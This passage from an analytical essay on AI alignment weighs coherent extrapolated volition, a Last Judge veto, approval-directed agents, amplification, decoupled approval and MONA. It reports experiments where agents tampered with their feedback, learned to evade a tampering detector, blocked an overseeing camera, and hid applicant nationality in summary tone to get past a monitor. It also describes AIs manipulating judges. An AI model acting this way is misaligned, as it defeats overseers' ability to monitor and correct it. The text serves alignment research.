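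Coherence is strong agreement among many people whose wishes on the matter have little spread or muddle, without strong disagreement from others. It is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity may cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also proposed that as our extrapolated selves grow more distant from us, their approval should lose weight much faster than their objections. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky soon doubted these rules, because requiring broad agreement could also block improvements to the procedure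 itself. He kept them only as a possible part of the first version.

### The case that CEV escapes the objection

Armstrong's inspectors look at a finished world and approve or reject it, but CEV includes no such inspection, at least until a late safety check. So the early commenter on Armstrong's post who rejected judging worlds through a window could accept the siren argument and still keep CEV.

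Hiding horrors is much harder without a window, because the "knew more" condition requires the AI to take into account any it knows about, as it would when estimating an ideal advisor's verdict.

The lack of a search matters even more. An optimizer that searches for the highest J(x) tends to pick options the judge overrates, while an AI that predicts what people would want is only trying to be accurate. Yudkowsky wanted to set up the problem so that finding the answer would be "a question of simple fact." The AI may get the fact wrong, but it has no reason to prefer errors that make a particular world look good.

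CEV also has some defense against seduction. The AI is supposed to exclude from people's extrapolated volition whatever they would want excluded, which presumably covers changes produced by flashing colors or hypnotic prose. A trick that works on one person may also fail on others, and their strong opposition would reduce coherence.

So CEV avoids the problem in Armstrong's original thought experiment. But before the AI can predict what people would think if they knew more, someone has to decide what those people would learn and how they would learn it.

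### The same arguments in a different order

Yudkowsky describes the ideal result as what would happen if someone reached into your mind and upgraded it. They might insert new knowledge, have you think for a year, or watch how your opinions changed over fifty years of growing up. The changes in any upgrade happen in some order, and that order can affect the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nadia is undecided about how to settle moral questions and gives equal weight to her intuitions about particular cases and to simple general principles. She will read two essays. Essay A argues that intuitions are the better guide, and essay B argues that principles are. Essay A scores 0.9 when judged by intuition and 0.3 when judged by principle, and essay B's scores are the reverse. Nadia accepts an essay if its weighted score is at least 0.5, and then gives a weight of 0.9 to the guide it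 recommends.

If she reads A first, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so she accepts it and now gives intuition a weight of 0.9. Then she reads B, which scores 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and rejects it. Reading both essays again changes nothing. If she reads B first, then by the same arithmetic she accepts B, rejects A and relies on principles from then on.

The AI next checks whether Nadia would support replacing humanity with a far larger population of simple, contented minds. The version of Nadia who trusts her intuitions is appalled, while the version who trusts principles agrees because she thinks more happiness is better. Both have read the same essays and neither made an obvious mistake, but each thinks the other went wrong early on.

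Yudkowsky's answer is that the AI should extrapolate in both orders, record the difference as spread, and leave the question open. If the two orders are equally plausible, Nadia's volition does not support replacing humanity. In 2008 a critic raised a similar worry, that someone's mood when hearing an argument might affect which arguments they came to trust. The reply was that an AI should act only where coherence exists.

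Sixteen years later, critics on LessWrong still doubted that much coherence would remain once the AI had allowed for every order and every chance event. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and says the AI should then report this and stop.

Some defenders of CEV think that order matters less than it seems. One imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together comfortably until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this community might choose very different futures, but the defender would be happy with a random one of those futures. Another guessed that the results of moderate extrapolation are fairly stable, for example when people are imagined as twice as smart, with ten times as long to think and ten times as much information. With ever more resources, the results might scatter among many endpoints,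 so on this view the AI should stop extrapolating while they still agree.

These replies deal well with disagreement, but a siren may produce none. The idea Carlsmith describes, which takes over everyone who encounters it, would take over both Nadias, whichever essay they read first. The AI would then find little spread and a great deal of coherence. Spread measures how much the outcome depends on the route, so the AI can't use it to detect a mistake that every route leads to.

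### Choosing among extrapolations

If the first procedure finds no coherence, the designers will want to try another. Yudkowsky recognizes the danger but would let the AI look for a procedure that produces a coherent answer, provided it considers few procedures, accepts the first adequate one instead of the best, and never forces agreement where none exists. In his example, the procedures differ only in how far the AI extrapolates and which of two orders of evaluation it uses.

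The restrictions make sense because a search for coherence compares ways of extrapolating people and scores each by how strongly the extrapolated people agree. An extrapolation that brainwashed everyone into the same belief would score extremely well.

For example, suppose that one procedure in a thousand leads everyone to the same false belief and produces more agreement than any honest procedure. An AI that tries two procedures at random has a 0.2% chance of picking a bad one. If it tries a thousand, the chance is 63%, and if it tries ten thousand, they will almost certainly include a bad one, which the AI will rank first. Yudkowsky had thus limited the search at the point where the siren argument would apply, ten years before Armstrong's post.

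Designers can also get more agreement by changing whom they extrapolate. A LessWrong contributor proposed a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners, partly because people with similar ideas would have less spread and muddle. But their agreement would also be weaker evidence, because people who think alike tend to make the same mistakes. The contributor conceded that one person or ideology might come to influence the whole group.

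Yudkowsky opposes letting programmers select the wise and kind, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy." But he admits that programmers will influence the outcome whatever they do. Different reasonable definitions of volition may lead to different endpoints, each of them best by its own standard. The AI could predict which endpoint humane philosophers would prefer, though it would need some definition of volition to extrapolate the philosophers. If several acceptable endpoints remain, Yudkowsky doesn't mind which one humanity reaches, as long as it is a nice place to live. But a siren endpoint would also be best by its own standard, so someone needs another way to tell whether an endpoint is nice.

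### Whether the extrapolated people speak for us

Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could say how to program one. By then he would have rejected many of his people's beliefs, and his earlier self might not recognize him.

Yudkowsky's main protection against this is to have CEV rely mostly on medium-distance wishes, which people would come to see as obvious after enough education. Extrapolated selves who have become incomprehensible can warn us away from things, but the AI needs much stronger support before it acts on their positive wishes. Yudkowsky can imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason to do it.

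However, vetoes can steer the future more than this suggests. If ten futures are possible and the distant selves rule out nine, they have chosen the tenth. Yudkowsky would require less consensus for vetoes that rule out narrower slices of the future, so a series of narrow vetoes might produce an outcome that his rule would block if it were demanded all at once.

Distance is also the wrong measure for detecting seduction, because a wish counts as close if people would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and people readily agree with seductive ideas. A check based on distance would therefore miss a flattering value that everybody likes, even though it would catch an alien one that nobody understands.

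Extrapolating in small steps does not solve this either. Yudkowsky points out that the AI cannot start with the judgment of a wiser you, because it doesn't yet know what you would count as wiser. It has to start from your present idea of wisdom, work out how that idea would change if you knew more, and then predict what that improved self would choose. Each self may approve of the next, but the first could still be horrified by the last, just as a person can agree to a hundred small compromises and become someone they would have refused to become in a single step. The AI would record the growing distance from your present self, but someone would have to decide how much distance is acceptable.

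### Finding an outcome that carries out the volition

Even if an AI correctly predicts what people would want, it must still find a way to bring it about. Suppose it predicts that people would want less disease without losing their freedom. If it then scores plans by a rough measure of freedom, it may find one that preserves only the appearance of freedom, and the problem of marketing worlds would return even though the extrapolation had succeeded.

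The AI could avoid rough measures by predicting what extrapolated people who had all the facts would think of each plan. But searching for plans with high predicted approval would favor those that the AI or the extrapolated people overrate.

Yudkowsky's most ambitious version of the task, which he phrases at one point as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run," raises the same problem. If extrapolated people would design the program themselves, the AI only has to predict their design. But if the AI generates programs and runs whichever one they would like best, it is searching an enormous set for whatever wins approval. CEV resists siren worlds much better if the extrapolated people design the program than if they only judge candidates, and the 2004 text allows either reading.

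The AI's own influence makes this harder, because the AI has to predict what people will value while its actions help to shape those values. Yudkowsky was still working on how to order these steps to avoid an endless loop. Suppose people would come to love either of two futures once they lived in it. Either prediction would come true if the AI acted on it, so an AI that chose the future with the happiest predicted inhabitants might choose the one that changed them most.

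Modest aims reduce all of these risks. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give civilization emergency first aid and leave them to do the rest. It would take measures that were good enough across the whole range of likely wishes instead of looking for a perfect future, so it wouldn't need to search very hard. The reply to the commenter who preferred CEV, under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, similarly suggested that satisficing or a constrained search might make even judgment through a window usable. If so, much of the protection comes from the modest aims, and a window with equally modest aims might be partly protected too.

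### Yudkowsky's precautions and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to fail "visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes were too chaotic. When spread and muddle were too high, the AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

He also describes a safeguard in which the AI replaces itself with something people would prefer, or shuts down, if their extrapolated wishes include not having those wishes carried out. The AI also looks for future regrets, so that it can change its plans today if people would discover something horrifying in fifty years.

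These precautions may not be enough, because humanity's wishes may be coherent and terrible. Yudkowsky sees a real possibility that most people's extrapolated wishes would be selfish. These people might support a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. They would support it without being deceived, because they would know about the torture and not care.

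Yudkowsky's last resort is a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI takes irreversible action. The judge returns a single bit, which lets the AI go ahead or stops it. Yudkowsky allows the programmers an off switch, but they may not keep adjusting a running CEV until they like the result, since that would amount to taking over the world.

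If the judge says no, the programmers may try another approach, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts in total. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing among 16 would give them 4 bits, and he would consider them incompetent if they needed that many attempts.

The limit on attempts also prevents retrying until the judge approves, which would turn the veto into a search for approval. Suppose every attempt produces a bad outcome and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that the judge approves at least one is 27% within three attempts and 81% within 16.

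#### Another inspector to fool

The Last Judge inspects a finished outcome, so the last step reintroduces the reliance on inspection that CEV had avoided. The judge might be less vulnerable than Armstrong's inspectors, because CEV did not select the outcome for its appeal to the judge. A bad outcome caused by an ordinary prediction error may look bad, in which case the judge will probably stop it.

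But a judge who can stop the AI is an obstacle to its goals. If the AI has settled on the wrong volition, it may have a reason to present the outcome in whatever way is most likely to win approval. In a later discussion, Armstrong argued that an AI could create a siren world with truthful text alone if it chose what to describe and how to answer questions. He thought that the more information the AI passes to a person, the more opportunity it has for seduction. Restricting a Last Judge to a one-bit verdict limits the judge's power over the outcome, but it doesn't limit the AI's influence over the judge, who must take in a great deal of information to judge a whole future.

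The judge may also reject good futures. Yudkowsky thinks something in humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us, however well things go. Americans in 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 revolting, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

Together, these weaknesses can make the judge's approval evidence that an outcome is bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of extrapolations end badly, and that the judge is shocked by 40% of the good outcomes and vetoes them. If the judge also vetoes 70% of the bad outcomes, only about 5% of approved outcomes are bad. But if the bad outcomes are sirens and the judge vetoes only 5% of them, about 15% of approved outcomes are bad, up from 10% before the judge's review. The veto still lowers the overall chance of a bad outcome from 10% to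 9.5%, but it would be a mistake to take the judge's approval as reassurance.

Yudkowsky illustrates how hard the decision might be with a case in which extrapolated humanity decides that infants should develop according to their own present wishes, which do not include becoming ordinary adults. The judge sees grieving parents and reads sage philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get at least one wrong. The judge may block moral progress by trusting present intuitions, or approve a siren world by trusting the justifications. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary, and thinks people should use a better theory of friendly AI to decide.

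### A process that checks only itself

The escape hatch relies on the extrapolated people to notice that something has gone wrong. In a July 2015 post, Armstrong discussed why this kind of check might fail. He focused on "self-referential convergence criteria," which determine whether a process has finished based only on the state it has reached.

Someone trying to make their moral views consistent needs to know when to stop. A natural rule is to stop once the views agree with one another and the person no longer feels any urge to change them, or to change the rules for changing them. But the person is then using only their final views to judge whether they should have stopped there. Someone exploring a possible future might become so enamored of it that they overwrote every objection they had, and they would pass the test because they had no further urge to change. Armstrong thought people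 fall into such traps very easily, and that lost values tend not to come back.

Let v be a set of values and f(v) the values that someone with v would adopt after further reflection. The process stops when f(v) = v. Both of Nadia's final positions satisfy this equation, and so would the position of someone who had come to care about nothing and saw no reason to change. The equation identifies stable values, but values can be stable because they are right or because adopting them removed whatever would have corrected them. One commenter noted that the process would end even sooner if the person lost the urge to be consistent.

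Another commenter replied that self-consistency, properly understood, would expose a siren world. On this view, dropping a value doesn't make a moral system more consistent, because the result conflicts with the original system. A better morality describes the old values more accurately and extends them to new situations. A siren world can attract people only by seeming to satisfy values that it doesn't, or by replacing one of their values with a poor approximation. Once they notice the mismatch, they can correct it. If they had stopped reflecting because more thought didn't seem worth the effort, discovering that they lived in a siren world would be a good reason to resume.

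This is a good reply to concealment. Someone who still hates suffering and discovers that their world is full of it will see a contradiction, and more reflection will help. The reply works less well against seduction, because a person who no longer hates suffering has no contradiction to notice. The commenter could say that the new values contradict the old ones, but that is a different test, comparing the endpoint with the starting point. A strict version of that test would also prevent moral progress, since the values of 2000 would fail it if the starting point were 1800. A looser version needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Armstrong answered that this was the real challenge, because people are very vulnerable to certain tricks and some AIs might be vulnerable to others.

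A participant then gave a real example, saying that Westerners have largely stopped honoring their ancestors because it is expensive and the ancestors do not complain, even though the practice is consistent with their other values. Even a consistent morality might shed values this way. Armstrong thought that a fully consistent agent would keep the value and act on it when the cost was low enough. He was more worried about outside pressure, such as a powerful being that refuses to trade with anyone who holds a certain value. A third participant said that Westerners had changed their beliefs, not their values, because they no longer think the dead are around to be honored.

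An AI carrying out CEV would have to decide which of these explanations was correct. If people stopped honoring their ancestors because they learned something about death, "knew more" supports the change. If they stopped because it was inconvenient, they might wish they had not, and the AI should perhaps restore the value. The people, who no longer feel the loss, may be unable to say why they stopped. Yudkowsky promises that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," but people who have stopped caring about something will not scream when it is gone.

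## Approval-directed agents

An AI that relies on people's objections should get them before it does anything that might change what they care about. Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses each action using the judgment of a person whom that action has not yet affected. That person also has an easier task than under CEV, because they rate the next action instead of deciding humanity's future.

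### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano explains the design with two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

In the simplest version, Arthur can ask questions in English of a system that returns probabilities. Arthur asks how Hugh would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The real Hugh rarely has to answer because Arthur acts on the predicted ratings. When Arthur is unsure, it can choose to consult Hugh as one of its actions.

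A few hours is much less time than the deliberation in Christiano's 2012 proposal would take. Christiano thought the shorter deliberation was much less likely to change Hugh's priorities and would be easier for Arthur to predict.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose instead that Hugh rates how good each action would be. He gives the detour 0.999 in either case, and gives driving across 1 if the bridge will hold and 0 if it won't. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

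The design limits Arthur to its own ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think good, even if it can see better ones.

Christiano accepts this drawback because he expects mistakes to do less damage. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just works carelessly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has been approving actions that conceal the problem. Hugh can also approve changes to how Arthur makes decisions, or even a new overseer, so the designers don't have to get everything right at the start. One commenter warned that a manipulator would need to fool Hugh only once, by persuading him to hand over the job.

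### Making the overseer smarter

Rating an action is easier than rating the future of the universe, but Hugh still has to foresee the action's consequences, and he can't do that well for an agent much cleverer than he is. Christiano proposed to solve this by improving the overseer and the agent together through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Hugh begins with a weak Arthur that he can judge unaided. In the amplification step, he takes on several copies of it as assistants, and the team can judge harder cases than Hugh could alone. In the distillation step, the designers train a new Arthur to reproduce the team's judgments by itself. Hugh then takes on copies of the new Arthur, and the cycle repeats.

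Suppose Arthur proposes building a chemical plant. Hugh might ask one copy of Arthur to check the chemistry, another to check the costs, and a third to make the best case against the project, then combine their answers into a rating. The next version of Arthur could produce a similar rating alone, and a team of its copies could judge plans for an entire industry.

Amplification aims to keep the overseer slightly ahead of the process that proposes actions. Armstrong's inspectors fail because the search is much stronger than their evaluation, and amplification tries to reverse that imbalance in every round. For this to work, the overseer must also have access to what the agent knows, because even a very clever team can miss a fact that nobody gives it.

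Each round can also pass errors on to the next. If each round had a hypothetical 2% chance of introducing a flaw the team couldn't detect, the chance of at least one such flaw after 20 rounds would be 33%. Christiano's scheme requires even the early, simple overseers to approve of moving to stronger ones and to recognize real improvements. If they prefer assistants that merely sound wise, later overseers will probably inherit that preference.

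Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that IDA would work very well. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), he says that AIs built this way would not be powerful enough to matter much in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model, had probably solved an open problem in mathematics. The commenter suspected that the usual case against reaching superintelligence this way proves too much, or shows only that the result would not be aligned. Despite his doubts about IDA, Byrnes thinks approval direction may be worth keeping even if IDA fails, and he tries to separate the two.

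### Approval before and after the action

Byrnes builds on a distinction that Abram Demski drew in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent that predicts its future reward and acts to maximize it has an incentive to take control of whatever sends the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading means getting a reward signal directly, without doing what the signal was supposed to reward.

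An agent that evaluates plans with its current utility function avoids the easy problem of wireheading. Rewriting that function to output a huge number looks like a bad plan, because the new function's output doesn't raise the plan's score under the current one. But if the current function measures how much a human likes the result, the agent can still raise the score by changing the human, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading.

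Approval direction applies the same solution again, with the human in place of the utility function. As Byrnes restates it, an agent that maximizes the human evaluation it will receive has an incentive to deceive or manipulate the human. If the human as they are now evaluates the agent's plans, the plan "brainwash the human" generally gets a low score. Write J₀ for Hugh's standards before Arthur acts, and Jₐ for his standards after Arthur has taken action a. The two kinds of agent then follow different rules:

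- to maximize approval received afterwards, choose the action a for which Jₐ(a) is highest;
- to act on present approval, choose the action a for which J₀(a) is highest.

Suppose Hugh would rate an honest day's work 0.7 both before and after it was done. He would rate brainwashing him 0.01 beforehand, but 1 once he had been brainwashed. An agent that chooses the action he would rate highest afterward would brainwash him, while one that chooses the action he would rate highest beforehand would do the honest work.

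The second rule removes one reason to create siren worlds. An agent that follows it uses the original standards of Armstrong's viewer, so it gains nothing from how much the viewer would admire such a world after years of exploring it.

However, this protects Hugh only against changes that happen after he rates an action. He may still rate a harmful action highly because he doesn't understand it. The description he has to read before rating it may also change his standards.

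The line is also harder to draw when Arthur learns from examples. In one version of Christiano's design, Hugh sometimes rates past actions, and Arthur predicts the ratings he would enter for the actions it is considering. Christiano says that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these ratings, but he notes that its predictions depend on what it expects itself to do. Those expectations could confirm themselves. If Arthur expects to be honest, it predicts that a clear-headed Hugh would rate manipulation badly, so it stays honest. But if it expects to manipulate Hugh, it goes ahead because it predicts that he would rate manipulation highly once manipulated.

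### Agents that can alter their own ratings

There is evidence that training models on approval given after they act can teach them to mislead people. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 papers among its examples of reward hacking in language models, where a model gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They are Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and Williams and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

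In an earlier experiment, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measured how much the timing and source of approval matter. They trained agents in a simulated 3D environment where the distance between two blocks encoded the agent's latest score. The agent could change this feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and collect a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

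Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents on approval, meaning a rating of each action that took its later consequences into account. These agents tried to maximize only the rating for their current action. They tampered in only 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. They did not go looking for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to an apple.

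These approval agents still received each rating after acting, so an action could corrupt its own rating. Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval as a remedy. At each step the agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and learns only from a rating it requests for the other.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. Ordinary approval training gives working a 1 and tampering a 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the agent takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has just tampered in half the cases, which adds 5 to the average rating. Because tampering raises both ratings equally, working still gets the higher average, 6 against 5, and the agent learns to work.

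Uesato and colleagues prove that, if tampering affects every rating equally, this holds in general for policy gradients, a method that directly raises the probability of well-rated actions. They prove a similar result for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
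| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. That agent's 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental.

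Training an agent against the tampering detector can teach the agent to evade it. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode of tampering. They then penalized a new agent whenever the detector fired. That agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector strongly enough to end the episode. This is a small-scale case of Armstrong's claim that every new test becomes part of the criteria the search optimizes for.

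Decoupling relies on the assumption that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues admit is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings. Publishing an essay on the importance of publishing essays might be an example. Persuasion often works this way, since a persuader usually wants people to like one particular thing.

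In the earlier example, suppose that tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. An agent that tampers half the time would now see an average rating of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so it would learn to tamper. If it tampered less than 10% of the time, the average for tampering would be below 1 and training would discourage it further. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that decoupling can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are initially rare enough. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent that learns by trial and error, but less so for one that can work out in advance which actions would win people over.

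The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well people rate actions. Decoupling may even make rating harder, because people have to judge actions the agent never carries out.

### Judging a plan before seeing how it turns out

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, applies a similar idea to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize the sum of its rewards in an episode, so it may do something useless or harmful now because it leads to more reward later. A MONA agent maximizes only r + A at each step, where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks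 worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ten with the same answer. Its code passed them easily but did badly on separate, good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, because it gained nothing when easy tests raised its later score.

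In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor detected almost no mentions of it.

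The model had encoded applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the model described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only her nationality, to English, it raised her very low disposable income as a concern. The model then based its decision on the tone of the summary. As with Velleman's two presentations of the same facts, the summaries led to different verdicts without disagreeing on the facts. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

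The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In another test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with a measured outcome. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scored the decision it made. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy with its tone, and nationality affected decisions again. They concluded that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

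That conclusion brings back a problem for a judge facing siren worlds, because siren worlds excel at seeming good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they don't claim to have solved this problem. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current step, for example by making a human rater expect good results. Letting the agent explain its action before the rating can make this manipulation easier.

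Judges who can't see outcomes may also approve more harmful actions. Liang and colleagues (2025) instead showed overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's advice to make them less swayed by flattery. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to withhold outcomes and use other methods against single-step manipulation, because showing outcomes brings back the agent's incentive for long schemes. The better choice depends on whether the greater danger is an agent misleading judges about a single action or staging the outcomes they see.

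MONA also requires designers to decide how much counts as a single step. If one step is large enough to contain an entire deception, the method gives no protection. Very short steps make each action easier to judge but leave less room for useful planning. The agent also gives up good plans that nobody would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a mistake and later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehavior they expected developers to be able to detect and correct.

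### Siren actions

An approval-directed agent still chooses whichever action its judge, Hugh, rates highest. If Hugh overrates some actions, the agent will tend to find them. A siren action would be one that he finds irresistible and that does terrible harm. If Hugh rates an action before the agent takes it, the action itself can't have corrupted his judgment, but he can still be wrong.

In a debate with Christiano about how an AI could learn human values, a commenter warned that optimizing for human approval is prone to marketing worlds. The commenter thought this approach less dangerous than some alternatives, because it gives an AI no incentive to take over the world, but feared that it might produce "a hyper-efficient memetic virus", an idea that spreads because it is so persuasive. Amplification might not stop such an idea, because Hugh's assistants are copies of one system, and an argument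 that persuades one of them may well persuade them all.

Another commenter imagined an unlimited computer running a perfect simulation of Hugh, who reads a description of each possible action and turns a dial to show his approval. The commenter expected the search to find a sequence of actions whose description would brainwash Hugh into approving it. According to the reply, this happens only if the computer searches over whole sequences. If it considers one action at a time, it looks for individual actions that lead Hugh to approve. Another point in the reply was that the sequence would do its damage when someone described it to Hugh, not when the agent carried it out.

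That reply is less reassuring than it may sound. An action selected for its effect on a reader need not be harmful, but if the search selects for nothing else, the action may be useless or worse, like a marketing world.

The number of available actions also matters. Suppose Hugh badly overrates one action in a million. A set of 20 actions has only a 0.002% chance of including one, whereas a search through a hundred million actions will probably find about a hundred. If an action can be any text of 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible actions. Rating actions instead of futures then hardly limits the search, since a text of that length can set out a plan for almost anything.

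Christiano acknowledges several such problems but says that most have more severe counterparts in goal-directed agents. An AI that scores entire futures by Hugh's approval searches a larger set, can prepare Hugh over many steps before asking for his verdict, and has more reason to resist correction. He expects that an approval-directed agent that misunderstands what Hugh likes will usually be inert rather than malicious.

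He also hopes to apply approval direction to Arthur's thinking. An ordinary approval-maximizer might work out which actions Hugh would mistakenly rate highly and then take them. If Hugh had to approve of each step in Arthur's reasoning, Arthur would not look for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would rate that search badly. A commenter objected that this only moves Hugh's errors from his ratings of actions to his ratings of thoughts. Small steps of reasoning should be easier to judge, though, and an agent would have to get many of them past Hugh to find and exploit a flaw in his judgment. Arthur cannot check every step this way, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a calculation is itself a calculation, so at some point it must simply run its program.

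### Caring about the grade or about the work

Christiano's comparison with goal-directed agents is less helpful if designers could build an AI that doesn't try to satisfy a judge. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that they should. He objects to any AI whose main aim is a high score from a grader, whether the grader is a program, Hugh, or an idealized version of humanity. He applies this objection to approval-directed agents with a wide choice of actions, to amplification if the final agent cares about the overseer's ratings, and to much of indirect normativity.

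Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or make him care about working hard. A son who cares about her evaluation benefits from anything that would fool her, so he has a reason to look for it. A son who cares about working hard could also be fooled about whether he was doing so, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself.

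In Turner's view, building an AI like the first child sets two parts of one system against each other, with one searching for tricks and the other trying to resist them. He estimated about a 95% chance that people would fail to train a grader secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the grader were somewhat smarter. He advised against trying to fix the design by making the grader wiser or adding more graders, because neither changes the agent's incentive. He expected attacks on the grader to be fairly mild if the agent had only a few actions to choose from, but serious if it could choose among three-paragraph descriptions in English.

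Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, agreed that a search for high scores tends to exploit the grader's errors. But he asked how anyone would produce the second child. Training might instead produce one who values difficult challenges, enrolls in increasingly hard courses, and gets worse grades. Similarly, designers who wanted an AI to care about diamonds might accidentally reward it for thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. A powerful AI would pursue these mistaken values as effectively as another AI would exploit a mistaken grader. Shah also thought that an imperfect grader could still be good enough that a particular agent could not exploit its errors.

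Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. A person can love their mother without having a perfect definition of love, and small changes to that love don't turn it into something monstrous. But a single large error by a grader can determine the outcome if the agent searches through enough plans. Another participant added that designers of an AI built to satisfy a grader face two problems, because they have to give the AI the intended motive and then defend the grader against the AI. Shah was not convinced that two problems must be worse than one, because that depends on how large each is.

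Turner's argument is strongest against an agent that searches very hard for high ratings and cares about nothing else. It applies less clearly to the agents in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues. Those experiments measure which behavior a training method reinforces, and Turner stresses that an agent trained with ratings need not end up wanting ratings. He accepted that amplification might in practice produce agents with goals of their own. Approval would then be a way of teaching the AI values, and siren actions would be dangerous mainly during training, when a persuasive but harmful action might earn a high rating and so teach the AI the wrong values.

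### A stand-in for Hugh

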